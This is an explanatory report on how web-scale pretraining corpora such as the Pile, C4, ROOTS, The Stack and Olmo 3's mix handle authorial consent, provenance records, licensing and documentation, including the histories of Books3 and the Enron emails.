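# Consent, Provenance and Documentation of Web-Scale Pretraining Datasets

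## What pretraining corpora are, and what consent, provenance and documentation mean

A pretraining corpus is the collection of text that a language model first learns from. Developers cut the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feed the model a stretch of them, and have it predict the next one. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token the writer used more probable. Training on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. A later stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant.

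Most of the text in pretraining corpora comes from the web, and nobody asked most of its writers for permission to use it. Authorial consent is agreement from the person who wrote a text, as distinct from permission from the website that hosts it. Provenance is the record of where a text came from, who wrote it, and how and on what terms somebody obtained it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) also includes later transformations of the data in that record. Documentation is whatever the builders of a corpus write down and publish about it, such as a datasheet, which contains answers to a standard list of questions about a dataset.

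### From a web page to training text

A post on an amateur gardener's blog usually enters an open corpus through Common Crawl, a non-profit whose public archive of web pages goes back to 2008. The gardener can use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, to stay away, but few amateur gardeners have heard of it. The archive is not a random sample of the web. According to Ziems and colleagues, it consists of partial monthly snapshots, favours wikis, news sites, blogs and other user-written pages, and is heavily skewed towards English.

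The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its models together with their training data, published counts for each of the next steps in *Olmo 3* (2025). The archive stores pages as raw HTML, with menus, advertisements and scripts, so the institute first extracts the text with Resiliparse, a tool that strips the markup and keeps the prose. This step can lose information about provenance. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a newer pipeline, reports that Resiliparse does not reliably recover details such as the publication date, and that four well-known pipelines (those behind C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC) extract no such metadata at all. Processing can also remove notices about rights. Even the pipeline for *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, deletes licence statements from the running text as boilerplate, so a licence survives only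 if someone records it in a separate field.

The next step is to filter pages by rules of thumb. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. It dropped addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols, repetitive, or not marked as English by a language classifier. That left 38.8 billion documents, a cut of 84.6%. The English filter alone probably explains much of the loss, since only about 40% of Common Crawl documents pass the English test that *FineWeb2* (2025) describes.

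The institute removed copies in three passes, a process called deduplication. Exact matching cut the pool to 12.8 billion documents. A search for near-copies, such as the same article under two different page headers, cut it to 9.8 billion. A last pass deleted passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the pool, leaving 9.7 billion documents. The second pass can affect provenance because the institute kept only the copy with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies. If a gardening portal reposted the blight article, the institute may have kept the portal's copy and removed the gardener's own page.

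Finally, the institute sorted the pages by topic and gave each a quality score. The classifier that assigned the scores learned from positive examples (instructions with answers, forum explanations and chatbot conversations) and negative examples of web text, so a high score means only that a page resembles the positive examples. Ziems and colleagues cite work in which filters of this type, built on Wikipedia and similar text, favoured writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. The 24 topics and 20 quality tiers produced 480 bins, and the institute drew more heavily on the higher-quality bins. The main training mix included at least one token from each of 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start.

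At no point in this sequence did anyone check a licence or write to the gardener.

### Mixture weights

The last step before training is mixing. A corpus normally combines several sources, and the builders decide how often the model will pass over each. The mixture weight of a source is its share of the resulting training text:

weight = (size of the source × number of passes) ÷ (the same product, summed over all sources)

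Wikipedia's share of the Pile, an open corpus from the research group EleutherAI, depends on whether repeated text is counted. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives Wikipedia's raw size as 6.38 GiB out of 825.18 GiB, or 0.77%. Wikipedia was used three times, which makes about 19.13 GiB of training text out of 1,254.20 GiB, or 1.53%. Its share doubled rather than tripled because most other sources were also used more than once. The Common Crawl portion was used only once, so its share fell from 27.5% of the raw text to 18.1% of the training mix.

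The same thing happens on a larger scale in *Olmo 3*. The share of the pool and the average number of passes in the table are calculated from the institute's token counts.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of pool | Tokens in training | Mixture weight | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.8 |
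| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.4% | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 0.2% | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

How often a page is used can differ widely from the average. In one example the institute gives for web text, the bottom 40% of pages by quality are dropped, while the top 5% appear seven times. This is in some tension with the previous step, since the builders remove accidental copies and then add deliberate ones. Repetition also matters to writers, because heavy duplication makes a model more likely to memorise a text. *The Common Pile v0.1* gives this as one of its reasons for deduplicating.

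For the Pile, Gao and colleagues gave more weight to the sources they judged better. Researchers at the Allen Institute chose source weights by experiment. They trained many very small models (30 million parameters, 3 billion tokens each) on different mixes and, for each test task, fitted a formula that predicts the result from the mix. They then searched for the mix with the best predicted average, while avoiding more than roughly four to seven repeats of any source. They measured results in bits per byte, a score for how badly a model predicts the correct answer, where lower is better. With the optimised web mix, larger trial models improved by 0.056 on average, though 13 of the 54 tasks got worse, none by more than 0.035. The optimised mix gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software.

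So how often the model trains on the blight post depends on how pages like it affect test scores. A source's size on disk is therefore a poor guide to its influence. Anyone who argues that a contested collection makes up only one or two per cent of a corpus should say whether that is before or after repetition.

### Public, permitted, recorded

Whether text was public, whether its use was permitted, and whether anyone recorded this information are three separate questions. Saying that a model learned from "publicly available data" answers only the first, though people often treat it as answering every question about consent.

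The blight post was public in that anyone with a browser could read it, but many things can be reached online that nobody meant to publish. The Allen Institute collected its academic PDFs with a crawler that obeyed robots.txt and bypassed no paywalls, yet some of the files contained sensitive personal information. The researchers decided to ask whether each type of document was intended for public dissemination. In their example, a name and an employer on a conference paper could stay, while the same two facts on a bank statement would be grounds for removal. This test removed 4.9% of the PDFs that had reached that stage, although all of them were publicly accessible.

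Permission is harder because more than one party can give it. Gao and colleagues distinguished use that complies with the host's terms of service from use with authorial consent, since people typically do not read the terms and so complying with them does not imply the author's consent. They treated unknown consent as refusal. By that standard, the use of GitHub code and Hacker News comments complied with the hosts' terms but lacked authorial consent. However, they also counted authors as consenting when a reasonable person could not assume that their text would stay out of uses such as research. This treats expectation as agreement, and someone who expects their text to be used in research may still object to its use in a commercial chatbot.

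Recording is independent of both. If the gardener had put an open licence at the foot of the blog and text extraction had cut it off, the use would be permitted, but a later user of the corpus would have no way to know. Good documentation can also let outsiders see that permission is missing, though it does not supply that permission. Gao and colleagues openly listed five of the Pile's 22 components as having neither compliance with terms of service nor authorial consent.

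What can be fixed later also depends on the records kept. Gao and colleagues lacked the metadata to tell which individual texts were under copyright, so a user of the Pile who wanted to comply with local law could only leave out whole components. Removing one person's post this way would mean dropping the entire component that contained it.

### Dataset licences, document licences and the law

A corpus usually comes with its own licence or terms, but these do not necessarily cover the texts in it. *CORTEX* states under the heading "Data License" that Common Crawl provides its archive free of charge for any purpose, including commercial use. But Common Crawl did not write the blight post, so it cannot grant rights to it. The compiler of a dataset can license its own contribution, such as the selection, annotations or code, while the texts keep whatever terms their owners set. Anyone who wants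 to establish that a corpus is openly licensed therefore has to establish it for the documents. The Pile, for example, includes film and television subtitles. Gao and colleagues judged their use of the subtitles consistent with the terms of the site that hosted them, but added that the owners had never authorised that site to post them.

Using material without a licence can be lawful, because the law does not always require permission. Fair use, a doctrine of United States copyright law, allows some uses of a work without the owner's permission, depending on their purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. The EU's text-and-data-mining exception lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis unless the rights holder has opted out, and scientific research organisations may do so despite an opt-out. The General Data Protection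 Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires anyone who handles information about an identifiable person to have a legal ground for doing so, and consent is only one of the possible grounds.

Copyright belongs to authors and their publishers, but the GDPR protects the people a text is about, so if the gardener's post complains about a neighbour by name, the neighbour has a claim that the gardener cannot waive. Processing and distributing other people's texts may also infringe copyright, separately from training a model on them. Gao and colleagues complained that discussion of copyright had concentrated on training and paid little attention to processing and distribution.

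### Open and undisclosed corpora

The counts above exist because some developers publish their corpora. Most leading developers do not. Even when a model has "open weights", meaning that anyone may download the trained model, the text used to train it can remain secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Some projects are fully open, including one Mozilla describes in which a Swiss public consortium released its data and training code along with the model.

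The best measurements of what companies disclose come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The companies averaged 31% on how they acquired their data and 15% on its basic properties (size, languages, subject areas, outside access, and enough detail for someone else to rebuild it). Eight of the 13 scored zero on the basic properties. IBM scored 100% in both categories, so secrecy is at least partly a choice. Wan and colleagues name copyright litigation as one incentive for secrecy, which makes sense because a list of sources also identifies possible plaintiffs. The scores concern models from the first half of 2025, and California and the EU now require summaries of training data. For example, OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public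 data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and puts the size at "trillions of tokens". *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) adds that nobody outside the large laboratories knows how those laboratories' own crawlers find and prioritize pages.

This is why most of the evidence about pretraining text concerns open corpora. A researcher can search an open corpus for a name, count the pages from a given site, or train two models that differ only in whether their training data included a certain source. Even open corpora have small gaps in their records. For example, the training mixes released with *Olmo 3* are reconstructions of what the institute sampled during training. When a corpus is undisclosed, outsiders have to infer its contents from what the model reproduces, from website logs, or from documents disclosed in a lawsuit.

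How well findings about open corpora apply to closed ones depends on the kind of text. They probably apply fairly well to web pages, since Ziems and colleagues report that most developers use a web crawl that at least partly overlaps with Common Crawl. There is much less evidence for licensed archives, user conversations and privately crawled pages. Selection may also distort the comparison in either direction. A team that plans to publish its corpus has reason to be careful about what it includes, but a company that can afford to license text may hold permissions that no open corpus has.

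## How the Pile chose its sources: emails, chat logs, books and rejected fiction

EleutherAI's volunteers built the Pile without funding in the summer of 2020. They believed nobody had yet seriously documented a dataset meant for very large language models, and they set out to do so. Their paper gives reasons for most of the 22 components, names three collections they rejected, and grades every component on consent. Outsiders can therefore compare the builders' reasons with their choices, and the two do not always match.

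Most large models of the time were trained mainly on Common Crawl. Gao and colleagues argued that adding many smaller, better collections would give a model broader knowledge, so they aimed for variety and looked for kinds of writing that a web crawl mostly misses.

### Why each source went in

The Enron emails are messages to and from staff of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Gao and colleagues included them as examples of email writing, which the other components mostly lacked. They used Ubuntu IRC, sixteen years of logs from chat channels about the Ubuntu operating system, as a source of conversation because people write more spontaneously in real-time chat than elsewhere online. They added comment threads from Hacker News, a technology forum, for "high quality dialogue and debate on niche topics".

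The Pile's builders included Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 books, because the documents in it are long. They average 538 KiB, about 124 times the average for the Common Crawl portion. A model can only learn to follow a plot or an argument over hundreds of pages if it trains on texts that long. The builders also hoped the books would help models tell coherent stories.

The Pile's builders made the YouTube subtitles component themselves. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to generate search terms, mostly on educational topics, and filtered the terms by hand. For each term, they collected up to 1,000 videos and used an unofficial tool to download the human-written captions, which gave them subtitles for 173,651 videos. They chose this source for its educational material, popular culture, natural dialogue and text in several languages. When a video had captions in more than one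 language, they placed the versions side by side in one-minute segments.

All these reasons concern how a source would benefit a model. Gao and colleagues discuss the writers' consent separately and do not mention dropping any source for lack of it.

The Pile's builders relied on user votes to select material within several sources. OpenWebText2 consists of web pages linked in Reddit posts, and the posts linking to each page needed a combined score of at least three. The builders then used OpenWebText2 as the example of good text when they trained the filter for their Common Crawl pages, so Reddit votes directly or indirectly shaped 28% of the training mix. From GitHub, they took only code projects that more than 100 users had starred. Someone who upvoted a link in 2015 was probably judging whether it was interesting and did not intend to select text for a training corpus.

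### How much each source counts

The Enron emails take up 0.88 GiB. The Pile includes them twice in its 1,254.20 GiB training mix, where they make up 1.76 GiB, or 0.14%. Books3 takes up 100.96 GiB and is included one and a half times, so it makes up 151.44 GiB, or 12.07%. A model trained on the Pile therefore gets about 86 times as much text from Books3 as from the Enron emails. The emails, chat logs, Hacker News threads and YouTube subtitles together make up only 2.2% of the mix.

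The Pile's builders gave the most extra weight to academic writing, which they considered their best text. They also gave extra weight to small collections so that large ones would not dominate. They limited each source to three passes.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the small sources made a difference by training three models of the same design (1.3 billion parameters) on equal amounts of text. One was trained on the Pile, one on unfiltered Common Crawl, and one on CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. They measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen, in bits per byte, where lower is better.

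| Test text | Weight in the Pile | Trained on the Pile | Trained on unfiltered Common Crawl | Trained on CC-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 0.14% | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| Hacker News | 0.62% | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.44 |
| Ubuntu IRC | 0.88% | 1.41 | 1.57 | 2.12 |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.60% | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.33 |
| Books3 | 12.07% | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.23 |

A model trained on the Pile had 21% less error on Enron emails than one trained on unfiltered Common Crawl, but 6% less on Books3, probably because the web contains plenty of book-like prose and very little private email. So a source with a tiny weight, like the Enron emails, may still improve a model a good deal on its own kind of text. Part of the Enron gain may be an artefact, because emails quote earlier emails and the Pile's builders removed near-copies only from its two web components. Some test emails may therefore repeat passages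 from the training data.

These results also don't show how much any one source helped, because Gao and colleagues did not train a version of the model without the emails or without Books3. The case for each contested source therefore rests on the builders' judgement. The Pile as a whole clearly helped with specialised text, but on LAMBADA, a test in which the model guesses the last word of a passage, the Pile model scored 50.1% and the CC-100 model 49.7%.

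### What they rejected

Gao and colleagues rejected some collections because they were too small or because their English portion was not worth including on its own. They explain three other rejections in more detail.

The Pile's builders considered including fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing characters and worlds. Hundreds of gigabytes of it are online, nearly all of it short fiction, which the Pile lacked. The builders left it out on logistical grounds, since other sources were easier to obtain. Those grounds would not stop a later team with more time from including it.

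Literotica, a site where users upload erotic stories, came much closer to being included. The builders had already scraped and processed it when they decided to leave it out. With fan fiction excluded, Literotica would have been the only dedicated source of short fiction, which they thought would bias the model. They also found a lot of stereotyping in the stories, including racial fetishes. And they judged that the material needed "significantly more investigation, assessment, and care" than they had given the other datasets, which implies that none of the 22 components they kept had received that much scrutiny. They did not cite the writers' wishes as a reason.

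The third rejection was the US Congressional Record, the official record of debates in Congress since 1800. The builders found a lot of extremely racist speech in it, including defences of segregation, and considered it inappropriate for a general-purpose dataset. Legislators speaking for the record have perhaps less ground than anyone to object to public use of their words. The builders included the proceedings of the European Parliament, which passed every part of their consent test, and the Congressional Record would probably have passed too. They also included Books3, even though it failed the test.

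### The consent test

The test has three tiers. The first requires text to be public, meaning "freely and readily available on the internet", which rules out anything behind a paywall or obtainable only through a torrent (a file that users share directly with one another) or the dark web. The second requires that the builders obtained and used the text in line with the hosting site's terms of service. The third requires authorial consent, with a generous allowance for what writers should reasonably have expected. All 22 components passed the first tier. The shares in the table below are sums of the components' weights.

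| Result | Components | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Public, within the host's terms, with authorial consent | PubMed Central, arXiv, FreeLaw (court opinions), Stack Exchange, US patent backgrounds, PubMed abstracts, Wikipedia, DeepMind Mathematics, Ubuntu IRC, EuroParl, PhilPapers, grant abstracts from the US National Institutes of Health | 46.4% |
| Public and within the host's terms only | Common Crawl pages, GitHub, Project Gutenberg, Hacker News, Enron emails | 28.6% |
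| Public only | Books3, OpenWebText2, OpenSubtitles, BookCorpus2, YouTube subtitles | 25.0% |

By the Pile builders' own grading, more than half of the training mix lacked its authors' consent, and a quarter also lacked the host's permission. That quarter comes from five of the 22 components, two of which, Books3 and OpenWebText2, are among the largest.

Gao and colleagues contradict themselves about two of the five. In the table of results they mark Books3 and OpenSubtitles (the film and television subtitles) as failing the second tier. In the text they treat both as passing it, though they call this "somewhat misleading" because the host lacked the owners' permission. The table is more sensible, because a site's terms mean little if the site had no right to the material. They also refer in the text to five datasets without permission of either kind, which is correct only if both fail. Moving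 the two components up a tier would cut the share in the bottom row from 25.0% to 11.4%.

The Pile's builders give no reasons for the grades in most rows, and some of the grades are puzzling. Ubuntu IRC is graded as having authorial consent and Hacker News is not, although both consist of conversations that anyone can read. Perhaps the builders thought that people in a publicly logged chat channel should expect researchers to use the logs. Project Gutenberg's books, all from before 1919, fail on authorial consent, presumably because their authors are dead. The test therefore does not track copyright, and a low grade does not always mean that anyone has been wronged.

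The builders defended using the five lowest-graded components by arguing that the datasets already circulated widely, so including them did little additional harm. They made an exception for the YouTube subtitles, which they had created themselves. But they had also created OpenWebText2 and BookCorpus2 by extending older datasets. The original BookCorpus, a collection of books by unpublished authors, had 11,038 titles, and EleutherAI's new download from Smashwords, a self-publishing site, had 17,868. The argument that the data already circulated does not apply to the additional books.

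### Where Books3 came from

Shawn Presser, an independent developer and co-author of the Pile paper, created Books3 in 2020 from a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private tracker (a members-only index for sharing files by torrent). The Eye, a website that also hosts the Pile, made the books available. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) reports that the collection has 196,640 documents, almost all of them copyrighted, and that they were gathered and processed in ways "not all of which have been publicly disclosed". The datasheet directs questions to Presser or The Eye.

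Books3 is the third-largest component of the training mix and one of the least documented. The appendix to the Pile paper has entries on how the builders obtained and processed each source, but the entry for Books3 says only "No additional details." The YouTube subtitles have a twentieth of the weight of Books3, yet their entry describes a three-stage procedure.

Books3 also shows a weakness in the first tier of the consent test. The builders' definition of public data excludes text that people can get only through a torrent, so books on a private tracker don't qualify. But the same books count as public once somebody puts a copy on an open website. Because the test depends only on where the latest copy is, almost any text can pass if someone else has leaked it first.

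The length of the books also mattered to the legal argument. Gao and colleagues argued that copying entire works was compatible with fair use because models need full texts to learn connections across long passages. The Eye later took down Books3 after a complaint from rights holders.

### How the Enron emails became public

The Pile's paper and datasheet give different accounts of where the emails came from. In the paper, Gao and colleagues write that the US government collected them in a criminal investigation. In the datasheet, Biderman and colleagues name the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate trade in electricity and gas, as the dataset's funder, but say the Department of Justice collected the emails. FERC's own orders indicate that FERC both collected and released them in an inquiry into energy prices.

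In February 2002 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told its staff to find out whether anyone had manipulated electricity and gas prices in the western United States. Companies submitted more than two terabytes of records, including Enron's emails. In March 2003 the commission announced that it would publish this material. FERC's *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003) excludes documents obtained from other federal agencies, so emails from the Justice Department should have stayed out of the release. The criminal cases were separate from FERC's investigation, but a federal prosecutor in Texas asked the commission to withhold certain documents that could affect pending trials, and it agreed.

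EDRM's *Still on Dial-Up* (2025), written by the general counsel of an organisation that works on electronic evidence, also says that FERC both collected and released the emails. The confusion may come from looser descriptions, such as the one in *The Enron Corpus* (Klimt and Yang, 2004), which Gao and colleagues cite for the dataset. It says the emails became public "during the legal investigation", which a reader could easily take to mean a criminal one.

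Three of the parties that commented on FERC's release plan objected to publishing employees' personal information, including private conversations on audio tapes. FERC called such conversations "unfortunate, but not sufficient to override the public's need" for the full record, and added that redacting everything would take too long. It gave companies three days to submit redacted versions of certain sensitive records, such as those with social security numbers, but Enron submitted none.

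The emails went online on 26 March 2003. FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004) describes what followed. Two days after the release, Enron filed the first of seven motions to have material removed, and worried employees began calling the commission's hotline. On 7 April a federal appeals court ordered the emails off the site, and the commission removed them the same day. Companies and individuals then asked it to withhold 124,697 documents permanently, not counting duplicate requests. In three orders over the next year, the commission approved 95,612 of these for re-release and withheld the other 29,085 (23%). The withheld documents included social security numbers, home telephone numbers, performance evaluations, personal photographs and some spam.

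Researchers wanted the Enron emails because nothing like them was available. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013), the original release contained more than 1.6 million messages in a format that researchers could not use, so Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000. Staff at SRI, a research institute, repaired the data, according to a note in the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015). The version that William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University distributed omits attachments and some messages that employees had asked to have deleted. *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set* (Berry, Browne and Signer, 2007) counts 517,431 emails in that version. The Pile has 517,401, so its emails almost certainly come from the Carnegie Mellon copy.

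Most of the people in the emails had done nothing wrong. Vincent Kaminski, a research director at Enron, had repeatedly warned about practices at the company. Ten years after the release, the reporter for MIT Technology Review browsed Kaminski's sent messages and found a home telephone number, his wife's name and an unflattering opinion of a former colleague. A job candidate Kaminski had once interviewed was upset to learn that the correspondence was public. The candidate is a hard case for any consent test because, although an employee might expect an employer to read work email, a job applicant had no relationship with Enron's regulator and no notice of the release.

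Later custodians of the Enron emails have been more careful. EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset* reports that EDRM withdrew two of its versions because they still contained personal information. The commission's official copy had been offline since at least August 2013, according to MuckRock's *Terabytes of Enron data have quietly gone missing*. Neither change affected the copy in the Pile, and researchers have since recovered Enron email addresses from models trained on the Pile.

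Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the people in the emails had no chance to consent. They included them anyway and recorded the fact.

### "Document rather than eliminate"

That decision followed from Gao and colleagues' general view that it is best to "document rather than eliminate" the worrying parts of a dataset, particularly one for general-purpose models. Whether text is unsuitable depends on its use. A program that detects hate speech, for example, has to learn from hate speech, while a reading tutor for children does not. If a dataset's builders describe its contents, each user can decide what to leave out.

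Gao and colleagues measured profanity in every component and counted which words appeared near terms for gender, religion and race. "Radical" often appeared near "Muslim", and the words most strongly associated with phrases such as "black man" included "unarmed", "criminal" and "scary". One of their training results also supports some caution about removing text. The model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl predicted the Pile's varied text better than the one trained on CC-100 (1.13 against 1.33 bits per byte). They suspected that the CC-100 filter had removed too much text that did not resemble Wikipedia. However, that filter selected for style and quality, so the result is little evidence of how much removing racist or private text would harm a model.

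Critics could object that the builders did not follow their policy. They admit in a footnote that they excluded several datasets, and two of the three exclusions they explain in detail were at least partly about offensive content. They also give no rule for when documentation is enough. They judged racist speeches in Congress unsuitable for a general-purpose dataset but included 196,640 books despite any racist passages they may contain.

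The tools used by the Pile's builders may also have missed what troubled them about the Congressional Record. The profanity checker looks for coarse language, and the builders warned that it was only a rough proxy. A senator's speech defending segregation in formal English would probably get a clean score.

A more serious problem is that documentation serves the people who train models. A developer who reads that the Enron employees never consented can leave their emails out, but Kaminski can do nothing with that information. Most developers also have little reason to leave anything out, since the dataset comes with every component already mixed in.

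The Pile's builders thought cleaning the training text was an unproductive way to address undesirable output. They reasoned that a person who reads something racist does not immediately adopt its views and can decide to reject them. They thought models should acquire the same ability, so that they could learn from "dirtier" data and even use it to better understand what not to do.

The comparison with a human reader is weak on the most important point, the ability to judge a text. A person usually comes to a racist pamphlet with opinions already formed and can stop to judge it. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the pamphlet like any other text, with no separate step for accepting or rejecting the content. But predicting a racist writer's next word is not the same as sharing the writer's opinions. A model has to predict text by both racists and their opponents, and later training can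 influence which of them it sounds like.

Gao and colleagues conceded that the technology was "not yet at this stage" and gave this as the reason for their editorial decisions. Their claim was therefore more a proposal for research than a defence of the Pile as released. Other researchers have since tested the claim by training models with and without toxic text.

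## How later open corpora changed their rules for inclusion

The Pile's builders picked 22 sources and gave reasons for most of them. Later teams moved, with some detours, towards rules that a program can apply to billions of pages. The model for that approach was C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which researchers at Google released in 2019, before the Pile. Other teams still draw on it.

### C4's heuristics and word list

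C4 comes from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) lists the researchers' rules for cleaning it. Their program kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with a curly bracket (usually a sign of computer code), and pages that a language detector did not rate at least 99% likely to be English. It kept one copy of any three-sentence passage that appeared more than once. About 750 GB of text remained.

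Another rule removed every page containing any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", a public list on GitHub, so a single swear word in a long comment thread excluded the whole thread. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, found that this filter also suppressed LGBTQ+ and African American English text. The auditors posted a version of C4 without the filter.

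The researchers based these rules on usefulness. They wrote that most of the crawl was gibberish or boilerplate, and that offensive language and source code were unlikely to help with the tasks they planned to test. They knew of an earlier corpus limited to text under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms, but set it aside as different in scope.

### ROOTS and the language communities

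BigScience, a one-year open collaboration that began in May 2021, tried to give people back the choice of what to include. More than a thousand participants joined the project, which built a corpus called ROOTS and used it to train the language model BLOOM. ROOTS contains 1.6 TB of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. The project's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), criticises earlier filtering for putting cheap "high-quality" text ahead of the needs and rights of the people in the data, where "quality" usually means whatever raises test scores.

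The BigScience organisers started with eight of the world's largest languages and added more African and Indian languages on the advice of language communities. After that, any three fluent participants could add a language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing. Volunteers identified 252 sources, many of them at hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that 62% of the text came from community-selected sources.

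BigScience defined high-quality text as text "written by humans for humans", whatever its subject or grammar, because it wanted accountable people to choose the content. It also used word lists to filter out pornographic spam, but asked contributors to leave general terms about sex off the lists and to keep pages when in doubt. Native speakers set the filter thresholds for each language. The filters removed 5% of Basque web pages, 17% of English ones and 49% of Bengali ones.

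The other 38% of ROOTS came from OSCAR, an existing corpus built from Common Crawl. Laurençon and colleagues said they used it because a model without web text would have been hard to compare with earlier ones, and because the chosen sources fell about a third short of the amount of text that suited their computing budget. They admitted a tension with their values, since it is "next to impossible" to identify the contributors to a crawl and ask for their consent. The same problem affects the community-selected part, where much of the Chinese text comes from another web corpus, WuDao. The 62% figure therefore shows how much of the text came from sources the community chose, not whether the writers consented.

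BigScience also planned a permanent body to govern the data. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed a Data Stewardship Organization in which rights holders, data hosts and developers would decide together how to manage a collection. The paper's list of values included the right of people and communities to "meaningfully control" whether public resources include their language data, and a right to share in the benefits. BigScience could not fully establish the organisation before training began.

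In the time it had, BigScience sought explicit permission from only some providers, including the newspaper Le Monde and the Allen Institute, which managed S2ORC, a corpus of scientific papers. This permission came from a publisher and a custodian, and the scientists who wrote the papers had no part in it. BigScience also kept its sources separate until late in processing so that it could treat each according to its own terms, whereas the Pile came already mixed together. After considering licences, privacy risks and agreements with custodians, BigScience released only 223 of the 498 components for direct download.

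### The Stack's licence rule and opt-out

BigCode, a project led by the companies ServiceNow and Hugging Face, selected code by its licence. For *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li et al., 2022), it downloaded 137 million public code projects from GitHub and kept the files under permissive licences, which let others copy, change and redistribute code with few conditions. This reduced the data for the 30 programming languages in the first release from 29.6 TB to 3.1 TB. The licence detector found no licence in 82% of the projects.

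They also excluded code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to do so on the same terms. Copyleft supporters had objected strongly that models and their output might violate those terms. This is a rare case of writers' objections changing what went into a corpus. In ROOTS, by contrast, a bug in the pipeline had limited the GitHub code to files under the GPL.

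A licence rule works only if files are labelled correctly. Kocetkov and colleagues learned after their experiments that they had wrongly counted several weak copyleft licences as permissive, and they removed the affected files. They also accepted a file if any project containing it had a permissive licence, so a restricted file could get in if someone had wrongly copied it into a permissive project. The Pile similarly counted pirated books as public once an open website hosted them.

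To test how the rule affected performance, Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on Python code and gave them 100 tries at each of a set of programming problems. The model trained on code under all licences solved 45.5% of the problems, against 36.0% for the one trained only on permissively licensed code. Some of the gap may come from quantity, since the all-licence dataset had nearly four times as much Python before near-copies were removed. The permissive model still roughly matched a similar-sized version of Codex, OpenAI's code model, which had scored 36.3%.

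Developers who had chosen an open licence years earlier had not necessarily agreed to model training, so BigCode added an opt-out. A search tool called "Am I in The Stack" showed people whether the dataset included their projects, and a later version let them request removal in two clicks. The counts in the table come from *SantaCoder* (2023), a paper on BigCode's first model; *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023); and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024).

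| Cut-off for requests | Who had opted out | What BigCode removed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 9 people | 138 projects (the licence rule had already excluded another 161) |
| February 2023 | 44 people | Their projects (no number given) |
| 20 November 2023 | 91 users and organisations | 1,561 projects, with 22,066 source files |

Lozhkov and colleagues do not say whether the 91 include those who objected earlier. Either way, the numbers are small; the last round removed about one file in 30,000.

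Few developers may have opted out because few mind, or, more simply, because few had heard of the tool. BigCode members interviewed or held workshops with 50 people. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, and none wanted to opt out. But the participants came from organisations with data in The Stack and from events on open data, so they were probably more favourable than most programmers. BigCode publicised the tool through posts on Twitter and similar channels, which may have reached only a small share of GitHub's many millions of users.

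According to Hughes and colleagues, the people who did opt out said, among their reasons, that they preferred opt-in, that using their code without payment was unfair, and that they feared legal liability if a model's output was traced back to them. Some thought their code was too bad to learn from. Only the owner of a project could remove it, so people who had contributed to someone else's project could not opt out. Copies in other people's projects were also hard to find.

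For The Stack v2, BigCode widened its rule to include files with no licence as well as permissively licensed ones. That is a large step, because copyright normally reserves all rights when an author attaches no licence. Lozhkov and colleagues explain that they still excluded commercially licensed files because the creators did not intend commercial use, and copyleft files because the community's views were uncertain and the volume was low. They give no reason in that passage for including unlicensed files. Including these files makes the opt-out far more important, since their creators had given no earlier permission.

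### From named sources to scored pages

The Allen Institute changed how it selected data between two of its corpora. *Dolma* (2024) describes three trillion tokens of English from web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedias, chosen to meet a written list of aims. The main training mix for *Olmo 3*, less than two years later, has no separate source for books or social media, and classifiers determined how often each web page appears.

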